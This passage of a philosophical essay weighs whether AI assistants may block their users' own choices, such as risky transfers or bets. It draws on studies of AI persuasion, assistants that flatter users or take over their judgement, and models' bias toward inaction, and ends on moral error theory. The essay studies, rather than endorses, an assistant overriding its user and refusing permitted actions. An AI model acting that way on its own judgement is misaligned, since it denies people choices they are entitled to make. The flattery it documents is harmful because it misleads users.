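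AI systems have become very good at this sort of exchange. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants discussed a British political issue by text message with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The AI moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of human persuader.

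The AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Its effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters more for some of Conly's examples than for others. Persuasion has to last for years to keep someone off cigarettes, although an assistant could repeat it every day. An evening is long enough to stop Daniel from placing a bet that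 he would not think of again.

An assistant could persuade its users without being secretive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably exaggerate the political danger of AI, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

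*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. But a political campaign first has to get a voter's attention, whereas Daniel has to talk to his assistant to place the order through it, so the experiments are a better guide to his case than to elections. They are still an imperfect guide, because the participants volunteered, and people give up an opinion about government policy more easily than a plan to get rich.

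An assistant's knowledge of its user may not make it much more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailoring messages to the individual worked better than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over humans mainly to how many factual claims it could make, and the advantage disappeared when they limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages.

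They also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people mostly couldn't tell them apart. An assistant with a mistaken view of Ruth's restaurant could therefore talk her out of a plan that suits her. She would still be free to go ahead, but the result would be the same as if it had blocked her by mistake.

Software can also change behaviour by slowing people down. Ahmed and colleagues describe a trial of an app that makes people wait briefly before a social media app opens and lets them change their minds. Over six weeks, the 280 participants opened those apps 57% less often. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a review which found that strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users.

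These findings weaken, but do not refute, the premise that gentle methods fail. There are now better alternatives to force than the weak nudges and familiar warnings Conly had in mind. But nobody in these studies was about to ruin themselves, and a method that persuaded half of the people who were would still leave the other half to do so.

### What liberty is worth to someone with an assistant

Conly thinks liberty matters less where people choose badly. In a passage that First Things quotes, she argues that the harm people do themselves when left alone outweighs the value of their autonomy. By that standard, an assistant that helps people choose well makes their liberty more valuable, because they harm themselves less when left alone. If Daniel now checks the odds of every investment with his assistant, there is less reason to overrule his decisions.

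She could reply that good advice from the assistant will prevent most of his mistakes, but that the choices that matter are the ones he makes against that advice. However, a larger share of the people who still disagree after good advice will know what they want, because the advice will have changed the minds of many who were confused.

Blocking Daniel may limit his liberty even though he chose to use the assistant. Kühler (2021) explains why in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*. Suppose a diet app learns from a user's health data to leave certain foods out of its suggestions. Someone who agreed to use the app has not agreed to every such exclusion, especially if they don't know about it. Kühler compares this to giving a friend general permission to influence your decisions. You could still object if the friend hid good options from you because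 he thought they were bad for you. Installing an assistant is therefore different from asking it for a block, as Daniel might have done in January.

### Blocking without police or punishment

An assistant could also avoid some of the harm that coercive laws do. Dworkin objected that criminal penalties punish people who don't deserve it, but an assistant that stops a payment punishes nobody. Kühler imagines a car that won't start if it detects a drunk driver. The device would mainly protect other people, but the method would work equally well for paternalism. It requires no arrest or trial, and a sober driver would not notice it.

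This advantage is smaller than it looks, because Daniel can open his broker's app unless the assistant can block that too, which would need the cooperation of his bank and his broker. A block does little good if people can easily get round it, but preventing that would require much of the control over their lives that makes coercive laws troubling.

The greater advantage is that an assistant can block particular choices. This matters for the asymmetric test, which weighs the gains to people in error against the losses to everyone else, because a larger share of the people stopped are in error.

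Suppose people ask their assistants to make 10,000 large transfers, and 2% of these are ruinous mistakes costing $50,000 each. The assistants detect 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flag 5% of the other transfers. A wrongful block costs the user $2,000, perhaps because a seller finds another buyer.

The assistants catch 160 of the 200 mistakes, which saves $8 million. They also block 490 of the 9,800 sensible transfers, which costs $980,000, so the net gain is $7.02 million. A ban on all such transfers would prevent every mistake and save $10 million, but it would cost the other users $19.6 million, for a net loss of $9.6 million.

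However, 490 of the 650 people the assistants block, or about three in four, are making no mistake. Sensible transfers are so much more common than ruinous ones that even a low rate of false alarms produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

### Warning people instead

The assistants could instead warn the same 650 people and let them decide. Suppose each warning costs $100 in time and annoyance, or $65,000 in total, and nobody cancels a sensible transfer. If half of the 160 people in error heed the warning, the net gain is about $3.9 million, much less than from blocking. Warning does better than blocking only if at least about 89% of the people in error heed it.

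| Policy | Net gain if 2% are mistakes | Net gain if 0.2% are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all the transfers | −$9.6 million | −$18.96 million |
| Block flagged transfers | $7.02 million | −$198,000 |
| Warn, and 50% of those in error heed it | $3.94 million | $349,000 |
| Warn, and 90% of those in error heed it | $7.14 million | $669,000 |

To do as well as blocking, warnings would have to stop a large share of the people in error. If those people gave up their transfers only as often as opponents of a policy changed sides in Hackenburg's experiments, blocking would do better than warning by more than $3 million. The required share rises slightly, to 91%, if warnings also lead a fifth of the 490 people who are not making a mistake to give up their transfers.

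Warning all 10,000 people would cost $1 million but would also reach the 40 whose mistakes the assistants missed. It would do better than blocking if about 80% of the people making mistakes heeded the warning. But people who saw warnings on every transfer would probably stop reading them.

An assistant could also warn people first and block anyone who still went ahead. If half of those in error heeded the warning, the other 80 would go ahead, along with the 490 others. Blocking them all would then save $4 million and cost $980,000. If 90% heeded it, only 16 of those in error would go ahead, and blocking would save $800,000, less than the $980,000 cost. So the case for blocking people who ignore the warning weakens as the assistant gets better at persuading.

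### When blocking does more harm than good

The case for blocking also depends heavily on how common mistakes are. If only 0.2% of the transfers are ruinous, the assistants catch 16 mistakes and save $800,000, but they also block 499 sensible transfers, which costs $998,000. Blocking then loses $198,000, and about 97% of the people blocked are not mistaken. A warning would do more good than harm even if only 7% of the people making a mistake heeded it.

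The cost of a wrongful block matters as much. At a 2% error rate, blocking does more harm than good once the average wrongful block costs more than about $16,300. A few disasters could raise the average that far. If nine out of ten wrongful blocks cost $2,000 and the tenth cost $150,000, because a family lost a house or a business missed a deadline, the average would be $16,800.

The assistants in the example also spot mistakes better than the evidence on regret suggests they would. Suppose they could tell ruinous transfers from sensible ones only as well as Ahmed and colleagues could predict regret, with a score of 0.74. If the risk scores of both kinds of transfer followed bell curves of equal width, the assistants would catch only about 23% of the mistakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the sensible transfers. Blocking would then gain about $1.3 million instead of $7 million, and warnings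 would do better if about 60% of the people making mistakes heeded them. Some ruinous transfers are easier to spot, especially payments to accounts that a bank already suspects of fraud, but others, such as Ruth's restaurant, are probably harder.

### Costs missing from the example

Comparing these totals assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The 490 people with sensible transfers lose money so that 160 strangers can keep theirs, and nobody asked either group. On Parry's view, a benefit can't justify interfering with a competent person who has rejected it. If all 160 insisted on their transfers after a warning, their $8 million would not count and only the loss of $980,000 would remain. If they had asked for the block in advance, their savings would count in favour of blocking their own transfers, but not the other people's. The totals also leave out whatever people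 would pay just to make the decision themselves.

False alarms would also affect some people more than others, because software that treats unusual payments as suspicious will keep stopping the same people. A woman who sends money to relatives in several countries, or a man who buys vintage motorcycles from strangers, might have ten transfers blocked while their neighbours have none. Each block might cost them $2,000, but together the blocks could make it impossible for them to live as they want.

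People would also change their behaviour. A fraudster could coach his victim on what to tell the assistant, just as some already coach victims to lie to their banks. Users might move their money by hand, and the assistant could then not warn them about the riskiest transfers. Daniel might also stop telling his assistant about his plans if it could use them to stop him, and it would then lack the information that was supposed to make its blocks better than a law.

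Above all, the example assumes that somebody knows the error rates. When an assistant blocks a transfer, nobody finds out whether it would have been ruinous, so if a system blocked everything it flagged, its developers could not tell whether it had wrongly stopped 490 people or 600. Warnings have less of this problem, because some people go ahead and others can see what happens to them. To find out whether blocking was justified, a developer could warn everyone whose transfer the assistant flagged, let them decide, and ask them a year later whether they wished it had stopped them.

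## Power, dependence and shared errors when assistants do the blocking

Only the developer could run that test, and nothing would oblige it to do so, publish the result or stop blocking if the result was bad. A government that banned the same transfers would have to answer to voters and courts. Conly argues for coercion by governments and leaves out paternalism by private parties, so even if all her premises are true, they don't show that a company may block Daniel's bet.

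### What a company lacks

Conly accepts some private coercion, such as pulling antifreeze away from her friend, but thinks it would be chaotic and inefficient as a general practice. An assistant that millions of people use would avoid both problems, since it would apply much the same standard to everyone at little expense. But the company running it would have a government's power to forbid things without the checks that democracies put on that power.

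People who live under a helmet law can vote against the legislators who passed it. Opponents of Pennsylvania's law eventually persuaded the legislature to let most adults ride without a helmet. Daniel has no vote on his assistant's rules. The company might change them if enough users complained, but it could also ignore the complaints.

People can also find out in advance what a law forbids. Developers' published documents are mostly principles, and models don't always apply them predictably. Daniel could read every page and still not know whether his assistant would block a bet at five times leverage. Retraining the model might also change the answer without anyone having decided that it should.

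Someone who thinks an official has misapplied a law can usually take the matter to a judge who doesn't work for that official. Daniel could complain to the company's own support staff, or sue and wait months for an answer. Singapore's restriction orders are also weak on independent review, but the police there act under a statute that parliament can repeal.

Users can easily leave a company, a protection that citizens lack against states. Daniel could switch assistants in an afternoon, so a block by one of several competing assistants is a much milder use of power than a state ban. But a block that he can escape by switching won't save his money. A company that wanted its blocks to work would have a reason to make leaving difficult, or to persuade banks and rival developers to adopt the same rule, and either would remove that protection.

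A legislature could close part of the gap by ordering the blocks itself, for example by requiring assistants to stop transfers to any account that the police have linked to fraud. The company would then be carrying out a public decision that voters could reverse. This works when legislators can specify what to block. If a law only told assistants to stop ruinous choices, the company's model would still determine which choices were ruinous.

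### Who has reason to get it right

The economist Edward Glaeser thinks evidence of human error should make people trust paternalists less. In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), he argues that people can reduce their errors by making an effort, and that they try harder when their mistakes will hurt them. Officials have the same mental limits as everyone else but less reason to overcome them, because their mistakes will hurt somebody else.

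Suppose a mistake would cost someone $1,000, and they think they have an even chance of making it. Each extra percentage point in their chance of discovering the truth is worth half of 1% of $1,000, or $5, so they will keep checking until the next point takes more than $5 worth of time and trouble. An official who cares a quarter as much about that person's welfare will stop at $1.25. If each point takes more effort than the last, the official stops sooner and is more likely to be wrong. Under fairly mild assumptions, the gap widens as the possible mistake gets bigger, so Glaeser thinks serious errors strengthen the case for private choice.

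Glaeser admits that the result could reverse if the person deciding for others can spread the cost of learning over many people. A developer that cared a thousandth as much about each user as the user did, but decided for a million of them, would value the same percentage point at $5,000. This helps with facts that matter to many users, such as whether an account belongs to a fraudster, but not with facts about one user, such as how badly Daniel wants to stop climbing ladders.

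Glaeser also argues that it is cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of consumers. He notes that in 2004 ten companies had bigger advertising budgets than the entire American campaign for Congress and the presidency, though he accepts that spending doesn't show what it costs to change a mind. Only a handful of companies make the leading assistants, so a brokerage that wanted them to stop blocking its leveraged products would need to persuade a few managers. Under a divided government, it might have to influence the legislature, the executive and the courts.

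Another of his arguments favours companies over governments. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the candidates. Someone who chooses an assistant gets the one they chose, so they have much more reason to compare assistants, though only if they can find out how each one behaves.

In *Expert Paternalism*, Blumenthal replies to antipaternalists that people are often not motivated to learn or to correct themselves. Daniel, for example, has $90,000 at stake and still hasn't checked his odds. Sunstein calls objections about officials' errors and interest groups "unhelpfully abstract" because they depend on assumptions that may not hold in a particular case. Glaeser himself says that his models are far from definitive and that governments may sometimes decide better.

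Conly replies that any system of law is open to misuse if people write and apply it carelessly. She thinks history shows that the benefits of having laws have outweighed the harm done by bad ones, and she expects the same of paternalistic laws. They need careful drafting and attention to how officials administer them.

This is a reasonable defence of legislatures, which have a long record and which elections and courts can correct. It is a weaker defence of companies. Banks have long stopped payments that look fraudulent, but usually because they suspect that the customer didn't make them. That is little evidence of how well a company would overrule customers who did. Avoiding wrongful blocks also costs money, and a company that didn't have to pay for its mistakes would have little reason to spend much on preventing them.

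### What happens when users reward the assistant

Developers have another incentive problem, because they train their models partly on what people like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often an assistant risks taking over its users' thinking. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the company's Claude.ai service from 12 to 19 December 2025.

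To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would end up with false beliefs, would leave moral judgements to the assistant, or would leave personal decisions and actions to it. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

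Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases.

Moderate and severe cases were most common in personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture or about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, such as a judgment on whether a partner was manipulative or a message written for them word for word, and they usually accepted what they got.

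The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the assistant's help against their own values, as some did by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

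These ratings support Conly's view that people often like things in the moment that don't serve their own ends. They are also a reason to doubt that companies would make good use of a power to block users. Daniel would probably give his assistant a thumbs up for calling his bet bold and a thumbs down for stopping it. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to encourage the people who most needed stopping. The developer also couldn't cite satisfied users as proof that the assistant was using its influence well.

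This evidence is limited because people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Developers also don't train their models on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, by having it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. The answers it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as unselected answers did, so this part of the training seemed neither to cause the problem nor to correct it.

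Other incentives could make a company block too much. If courts held developers liable when their assistants allowed ruinous transfers, but not when they blocked sensible ones, the cheapest policy would be to block anything doubtful. Companies would then err in whichever direction cost them less, which might have little to do with what users wanted.

### One model's mistakes

People who choose for themselves make different mistakes at different times. If a million people face the same kind of choice and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, about 100,000 of them will. If one assistant decides for everyone and has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average number of mistakes falls to 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million people go wrong together.

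If the assistant blocks an option, nobody can try it and find out that it was better. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) similarly thinks AI that nudges people on a large scale would inhibit the learning that happens when many people try things for themselves and adapt.

A bad law also binds everyone at once. But legislators normally debate a law before they pass it, whereas a model can pick up an unintended error in training. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a probable example in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to a range of language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did.

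In a second study, most models also leaned towards answering "no", unlike people, so rewording the question could flip their advice. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. After comparing models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers concluded that this training had probably caused both biases.

If the assistant preferred inaction, it would lean towards not placing the bet when Daniel asked it to. If he had scheduled the bet a week earlier and the assistant had to decide whether to cancel it, it would lean towards letting it go ahead. His savings would then depend on when he gave the order and not on whether the bet was sensible.

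A newer test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), measures this preference more exactly with 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, the question is whether the driver should tell a friend to put it down, and in the second, whether the driver should stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers "no" to both has no consistent view about the deer and is only avoiding action. Thirteen models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 11% for a large one.

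These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas that were likely to provoke the bias and limited the models to yes-or-no answers. Eight of the models averaged 30% on the chosen dilemmas but 17% on a random selection from the full set. The models they tested are also weaker than the best ones now available.

Asking the eight models to reason before answering cut their average from 30% to 14%. But the share of dilemmas in which they chose to act in both versions, which is equally inconsistent, rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the bias had changed direction instead of disappearing.

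Tests like this are sensitive to wording. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, and also not to let a model's judgement decide whether someone may move their own money. Models show bias outside moral puzzles too. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models making clinical recommendations were in many cases more biased than practising doctors.

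In one respect a shared error is better than a million separate ones, because a developer can correct it for everyone by retraining a single model. Conly's complaint that education can't cure people's biases doesn't apply to software. But somebody has to notice the error and agree that it is one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that mental shortcuts often work well, as Gigerenzer says of people's, so anyone who removes a model's biases has to choose which to keep. 404 Media quotes Cheung and her co-authors warning that the intuitions of laypeople and of the researchers who develop these models can be a bad guide. A company's bad choice would affect all its users.

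### Whether judgement weakens with disuse

An assistant that never made a mistake might still harm its users by leaving them unable to manage without it. Brendan McCord makes this argument against Sunstein's choice engines in the Cosmos Institute essay, drawing on Mill's view that judgement grows only with use. A woman who takes an engine's advice about a car may get a better car but no practice in working out what matters to her. Doing this once is harmless. If she does it for every important decision over ten years, McCord argues, she will still be free to reject the advice but will no longer have the judgement to do so sensibly.

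He thinks the process reinforces itself. The more the engine outperforms her, the more sense it makes for her to defer to the engine, and the less she practises. She would also find it harder to notice if the company began to use the engine for its own benefit. McCord expects people who never had much chance to form habits of deliberation to lose the most.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher sets this kind of worry against the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's claim that civilisation advances when people can do more things without thinking, because that saves their limited powers of thought for the moments that matter. Conly similarly says she would rather leave food additives to someone else. The writer Nicholas Carr objects that the savings are worthless if people's ability to think declines in the meantime.

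Critics of Carr's view often point out that Socrates made the same complaint about writing. Danaher doesn't think this settles the question, because assistants may affect people's thinking differently than writing did, and people can laugh at Socrates only because they know how writing turned out.

McCord's best evidence is a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with high-school students. Those who could use ChatGPT while they practised maths did 48% better on the practice problems than those who couldn't, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

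The version that gave hints is close to the guided practice that Conly, following Aristotle, expects to improve people's decisions. It prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better working alone than those who had practised without it, whereas her view would predict an improvement. The trial was also short and concerned schoolwork, so it is weak evidence about how adults would manage their money after years with an assistant.

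Some evidence suggests that people correct their own errors when they choose repeatedly and live with the results. Glaeser cites the economist John List, who studied people trading collectible cards. The more experience they had, the less they overvalued things just because they owned them, the error people seemed to make with the coffee mugs. This supports Mill on decisions that people make often, but it is less relevant to a bet that Daniel can lose only once.

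Dependence is a better argument against constant advice than against occasional blocks. If an assistant blocks one bet in ten years, Daniel still makes all his other decisions himself. If it recommends his lunch, his car and his pension, he gets much less practice at deciding, even though it never forbids anything. Someone who prefers choice engines to coercion therefore can't give dependence as the reason. Blocks carry a different risk, since people may take less care if they expect the assistant to catch their mistakes.

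People can also lose some skills without being worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which someone with GPS can safely forget. They think losing a skill matters only when people need it to see their situation accurately or act on their own values. Knowing when to overrule an assistant is probably such a skill.

### What appeals, audits and competition could fix

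Better institutions could solve some of these problems. If a company had to tell users about every block, give a reason, and lift the block after 48 hours unless an independent reviewer upheld it, Daniel would have much of what a court offers. If the company also had to compensate people it had wrongly blocked, it would have a stronger reason to avoid mistakes, which would narrow the gap in Glaeser's model. Appeals would do less for a user who had a two-hour deadline, or who had come to trust the assistant so completely that they never thought to appeal.

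Audits could help with shared errors and with assistants' tendency to please users, and outsiders can already run some of them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and used another model to judge the results against 809 criteria. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. When human experts reviewed a sample, the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases.

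A similar audit could check for flattery or a preference for inaction before a company let its assistant block anything. But simulated users can't show whether real users regret a blocked payment. For that, auditors would need companies' own records, like those Sharma and colleagues were able to study.

A free choice of provider would protect users from an overbearing assistant, especially if they could take their records with them. It would help less with shared errors, since all thirteen models that Lee and colleagues tested showed some preference for inaction. It would also undermine the blocks, because Daniel could switch to an assistant that would place his bet. Users could avoid this conflict by asking for a block in advance and agreeing to a delay before they could remove it, but that would protect only the people who asked.

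None of these measures would give users a say in which choices an assistant may block. That would require a legislature to set the rules or companies to let users vote on them.

Appeals, audits and competition would not prevent dependence either. They might increase it, because people have more reason to defer to an assistant that has passed its audits and corrects its mistakes. Koralus thinks the remedy is assistants that ask people questions and leave the judgement to them, much as the students' second version gave hints. Daniel's assistant could do this while he was still deciding about the bet. If it were going to block the bet whatever he said, he would have little reason to think about his answers.

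## Which objections remain if overriding a choice is not objectively wrong

Glaeser objects to paternalism on the grounds that officials have less reason than Daniel to get his decisions right. Parry objects that overruling Daniel for his own good violates one of his rights. Some philosophers think no claim like Parry's is true, because nothing is morally right or wrong. If they are correct, several objections to blocking Daniel's bet fail, and so does much of the argument for blocking it.

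### Moral error theory

Philosophers call this view moral error theory. J. L. Mackie (1977) named and defended it in a book that opens with the statement that there are no objective values.

According to error theory, someone who says that stealing is wrong means to report a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks or wants, but no such facts exist, so all moral judgements are untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares error theorists to atheists, who think that "God loves you" is meant as a statement of fact but is untrue because no god exists.

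Mackie had two main arguments against objective values. He thought differences between societies' moral codes come from their different ways of life, not from some societies seeing moral facts more clearly. He also thought objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, because simply knowing about one would have to move a person to act, whatever they wanted.

The philosopher Richard Joyce later restated the theory in terms of reasons in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* (Jaquet, 2023) gives examples that help explain his view. Etiquette gives you a reason not to speak with your mouth full, and your wish to avoid cancer gives you a reason to stop smoking. But someone who says that you ought not to set a cat on fire means that you have a reason not to do it even if no custom forbids it and you would enjoy it. Joyce denies that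 anyone has reasons of that kind.

Joyce asks you to imagine a version of yourself who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly. If that person advised you to do something, it would be odd to reply "so what?", but it would not be odd to say this to an impartial observer who told you that the act would increase the total pleasure in the world. Joyce concludes that, apart from conventions, you have a reason to do only what your better-informed self would advise, and that this advice depends on what you want.

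Jonas Olson, another error theorist, objects instead that moral facts would have to count in favour of an act in a way that no ordinary fact about nature, desire or custom could explain.

Many philosophers reject the theory because they are surer that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun than of any step in these arguments. Scholars also disagree about what Mackie believed. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not any kind of moral nihilist, and Moberger, in *Not Just Errors*, argues that he thought only some moral judgements involve objective values. Even people who doubt the theory can use it to find out which objections to paternalism depend on moral facts.

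### Why neither tolerance nor interference follows

If error theory is true, it is untrue that blocking Daniel's bet would be wrong or that anyone ought to save him from himself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) points out that even "It is right to help those in distress" is false under the theory. Conly therefore can't use the theory to dismiss Parry's right while keeping her own claim that the law sometimes has a duty to stop people.

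People often draw a lesson of tolerance from the idea that values are not objective.

1. There are no objective values.
2. So nobody's values are objectively better than anyone else's.
3. So nobody should impose their values on other people.

The second step follows from the first, but the third doesn't follow from the second. The third step's "nobody should" is a moral claim that applies to everyone, and if the first step is right, no such claim is true.

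The philosopher Bernard Williams found the same mistake in what he called vulgar relativism. In *Interlude*, a chapter of a 1972 introduction to ethics, he described it as "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". Vulgar relativists hold that "right" means "right for a given society", and that a society's morality is whatever helps it to function. They infer that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another's values. If a society's own code favours interfering, its interference is right by their definition, yet they condemn it by a standard meant to bind every society.

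Relativists, unlike error theorists, think that some moral judgements are true for some groups. The argument for tolerance fails on both views because it relies on a universal moral rule, and on either view there are none.

It also doesn't follow that people are morally permitted to interfere as they like, because error theorists deny that moral permission exists. Similarly, moving a salt cellar across a dinner table is neither a legal nor an illegal chess move, because nobody is playing chess.

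The theory also gives no one a motive to interfere. The philosopher Richard Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people kept the same concerns, and he asked what the difference was. Mackie replied in *Inventing Right and Wrong* that only the world with objective values has anything to back up those concerns, but he agreed that the concerns could continue unchanged. In a passage reprinted in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, he adds that a man could hold strong and thoroughly conventional moral views while believing that they were only attitudes that he and others held. A liberal who became an error theorist could therefore go on refusing to block Daniel's bet, and a paternalist could go on wanting to block it.

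### Conly's case as a conditional

Without moral facts, people can still make true statements about which means lead to which ends. Conly's argument can take that form.

1. Someone wants Daniel to get what he himself wants.
2. His bet would make that less likely.
3. Blocking the bet would do more for what Daniel wants, taken as a whole, than any gentler method would.

Therefore blocking the bet is a means to what that person wants.

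Accepting the conclusion doesn't commit anyone to blocking the bet. Daniel's wife might accept all three premises and still let him bet because she cares more about keeping his trust.

In his review of Conly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gerald Dworkin quotes James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, who thought compulsion bad if its aim was bad, if it was unlikely to achieve a good aim, or if its drawbacks were too great. Under error theory, nothing settles whether an aim is bad. But once someone has chosen an aim, people can investigate two questions of fact, whether compulsion would achieve it and what drawbacks it would have.

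The first premise matters more than it did in Conly's original argument. Daniel's wife probably cares about his aims, and a legislator might. The company that runs his assistant may care about them only as far as they affect its revenue. If there were moral facts, Conly could tell such a company that it had a duty to its users, but the conditional argument gives the company no reason to care about them. People who do care about users would have to change the company's incentives.

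Perfectionists can also use the conditional form. A legislator who wants everyone to be sober, whatever they want for themselves, can treat a ban on alcohol as a means to his end, and under error theory he has not overlooked any moral fact. Conly's condition that a law must serve people's actual aims therefore needs support from what people want, and it has a good deal, since most voters would rather not live by other people's aims. She could also hope to persuade someone bound by one of her laws that it got them more of what they wanted, whereas the legislator could not persuade a happy drinker of this.

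Adding up different people's gains and losses, as the asymmetric test does, needs similar support. Without moral facts, it is just what someone who cares equally about all of them would do. Someone who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it would give wrongful blocks extra weight, and no moral fact would make this a mistake.

### Whether anyone can still make a mistake

The conditional argument assumes that people can choose badly by their own standards. Some philosophers think an error theorist has to give up this assumption too. They argue that if there are no moral reasons, there are no prudential reasons either, which are reasons to do what is good for oneself, such as stopping smoking.

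Guy Fletcher uses this to attack error theory. It seems undeniable that some things are good or bad for people, so if error theory implied otherwise, it would be false. Matthew Bedke takes no side on whether the theory is true, but argues that the two sorts of reason are equally strange. Both consist of some fact counting in favour of an act, so any mystery about that relation applies to both. He compares people who accept only prudential reasons to someone who believes in no witches except those who can cast spells only on themselves.

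Jaquet replies that a combination can be strange when its parts are not. Causation is not odd, and neither are past and future events, but a future event causing a past one would be very odd. Similarly, an error theorist can accept that facts count in favour of acts and deny only that they do so regardless of what the person wants. On this view, Daniel can have a reason not to bet, because the bet threatens something he wants.

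Jaquet's reply protects Joyce's version of the theory but not versions like Olson's, where the problem is the very idea that anything counts in favour of an act. Bart Streumer, who holds such a version, accepts that all prudential judgements are false, and Jaquet reports that Olson is very open to this view.

A paternalist doesn't have to settle this dispute, because they can define a mistake without mentioning reasons. A mistake is a choice that makes the chooser less likely to get what they want, given the odds at the time. If Daniel wants to pay off his mortgage by 55, a bet at ten times leverage may make that less likely in the same sense that bald tyres make a crash more likely. Someone who believes in prudential reasons will add that he has a reason not to place the bet, but whether blocking it would help him get what he wants doesn't depend on that.

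There are facts about which choice is a mistake only where people's wants are fairly settled. Joyce's perfectly informed adviser is very similar to SuperReasoner, who might have no ranking of cake and fruit. If the adviser would have no ranking, there is no fact about which choice is the mistake, whether or not error theory is true.

Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes two ways of judging a person's values to be mistaken. An internal paternalist uses a standard within the person's own point of view, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, and an external paternalist uses some other standard. If error theory is true, no outside standard is objective, but there are still facts about what a person values. It is doubtful, though, that everyone has an ideal self whose wishes an official or an AI assistant could discover.

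### Sorting the objections

Several objections from earlier in the debate are moral claims, so they are untrue as stated if error theory is correct. Most also rest on some fact about people that would still hold.

| Objection | Under error theory | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is Ruth's to make | Untrue as a claim about a moral right | Law and custom leave it to her, and people benefit from this |
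| Overruling a competent adult fails to respect her | Untrue if it means that she is wronged | She minds it |
| People have a right to reject benefits | Untrue | Many people want a say in how others help them |
| Liberty is good in itself | Untrue | Many people want it for its own sake |
| Imprudent people don't deserve punishment | Untrue | Punishment hurts the people the law is supposed to help |
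| Outsiders can't tell mistakes from unusual aims | Unaffected | All of it |
| Companies and officials have poor incentives | Unaffected | All of it |
| One model can mislead everyone at once | Unaffected | All of it |
| People lose judgement that they don't use | Unaffected | All of it, for those who want good judgement |

The knowledge problem is that an assistant may not know how badly Daniel wants to stop climbing ladders, which casts doubt on the premise that his bet would defeat his aims. Poor incentives give reason to doubt that whoever blocks the bet wants to serve those aims. Shared errors affect whether blocking works better than gentler methods.

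These facts matter only to people with certain aims. A company that cared only about how often people used its assistant would have no reason to regret their dependence on it, and might welcome it. Daniel has a reason to mind if he wants to be able to judge investments himself, or to notice when the assistant gives him bad advice. Someone who wants neither has less reason to mind.

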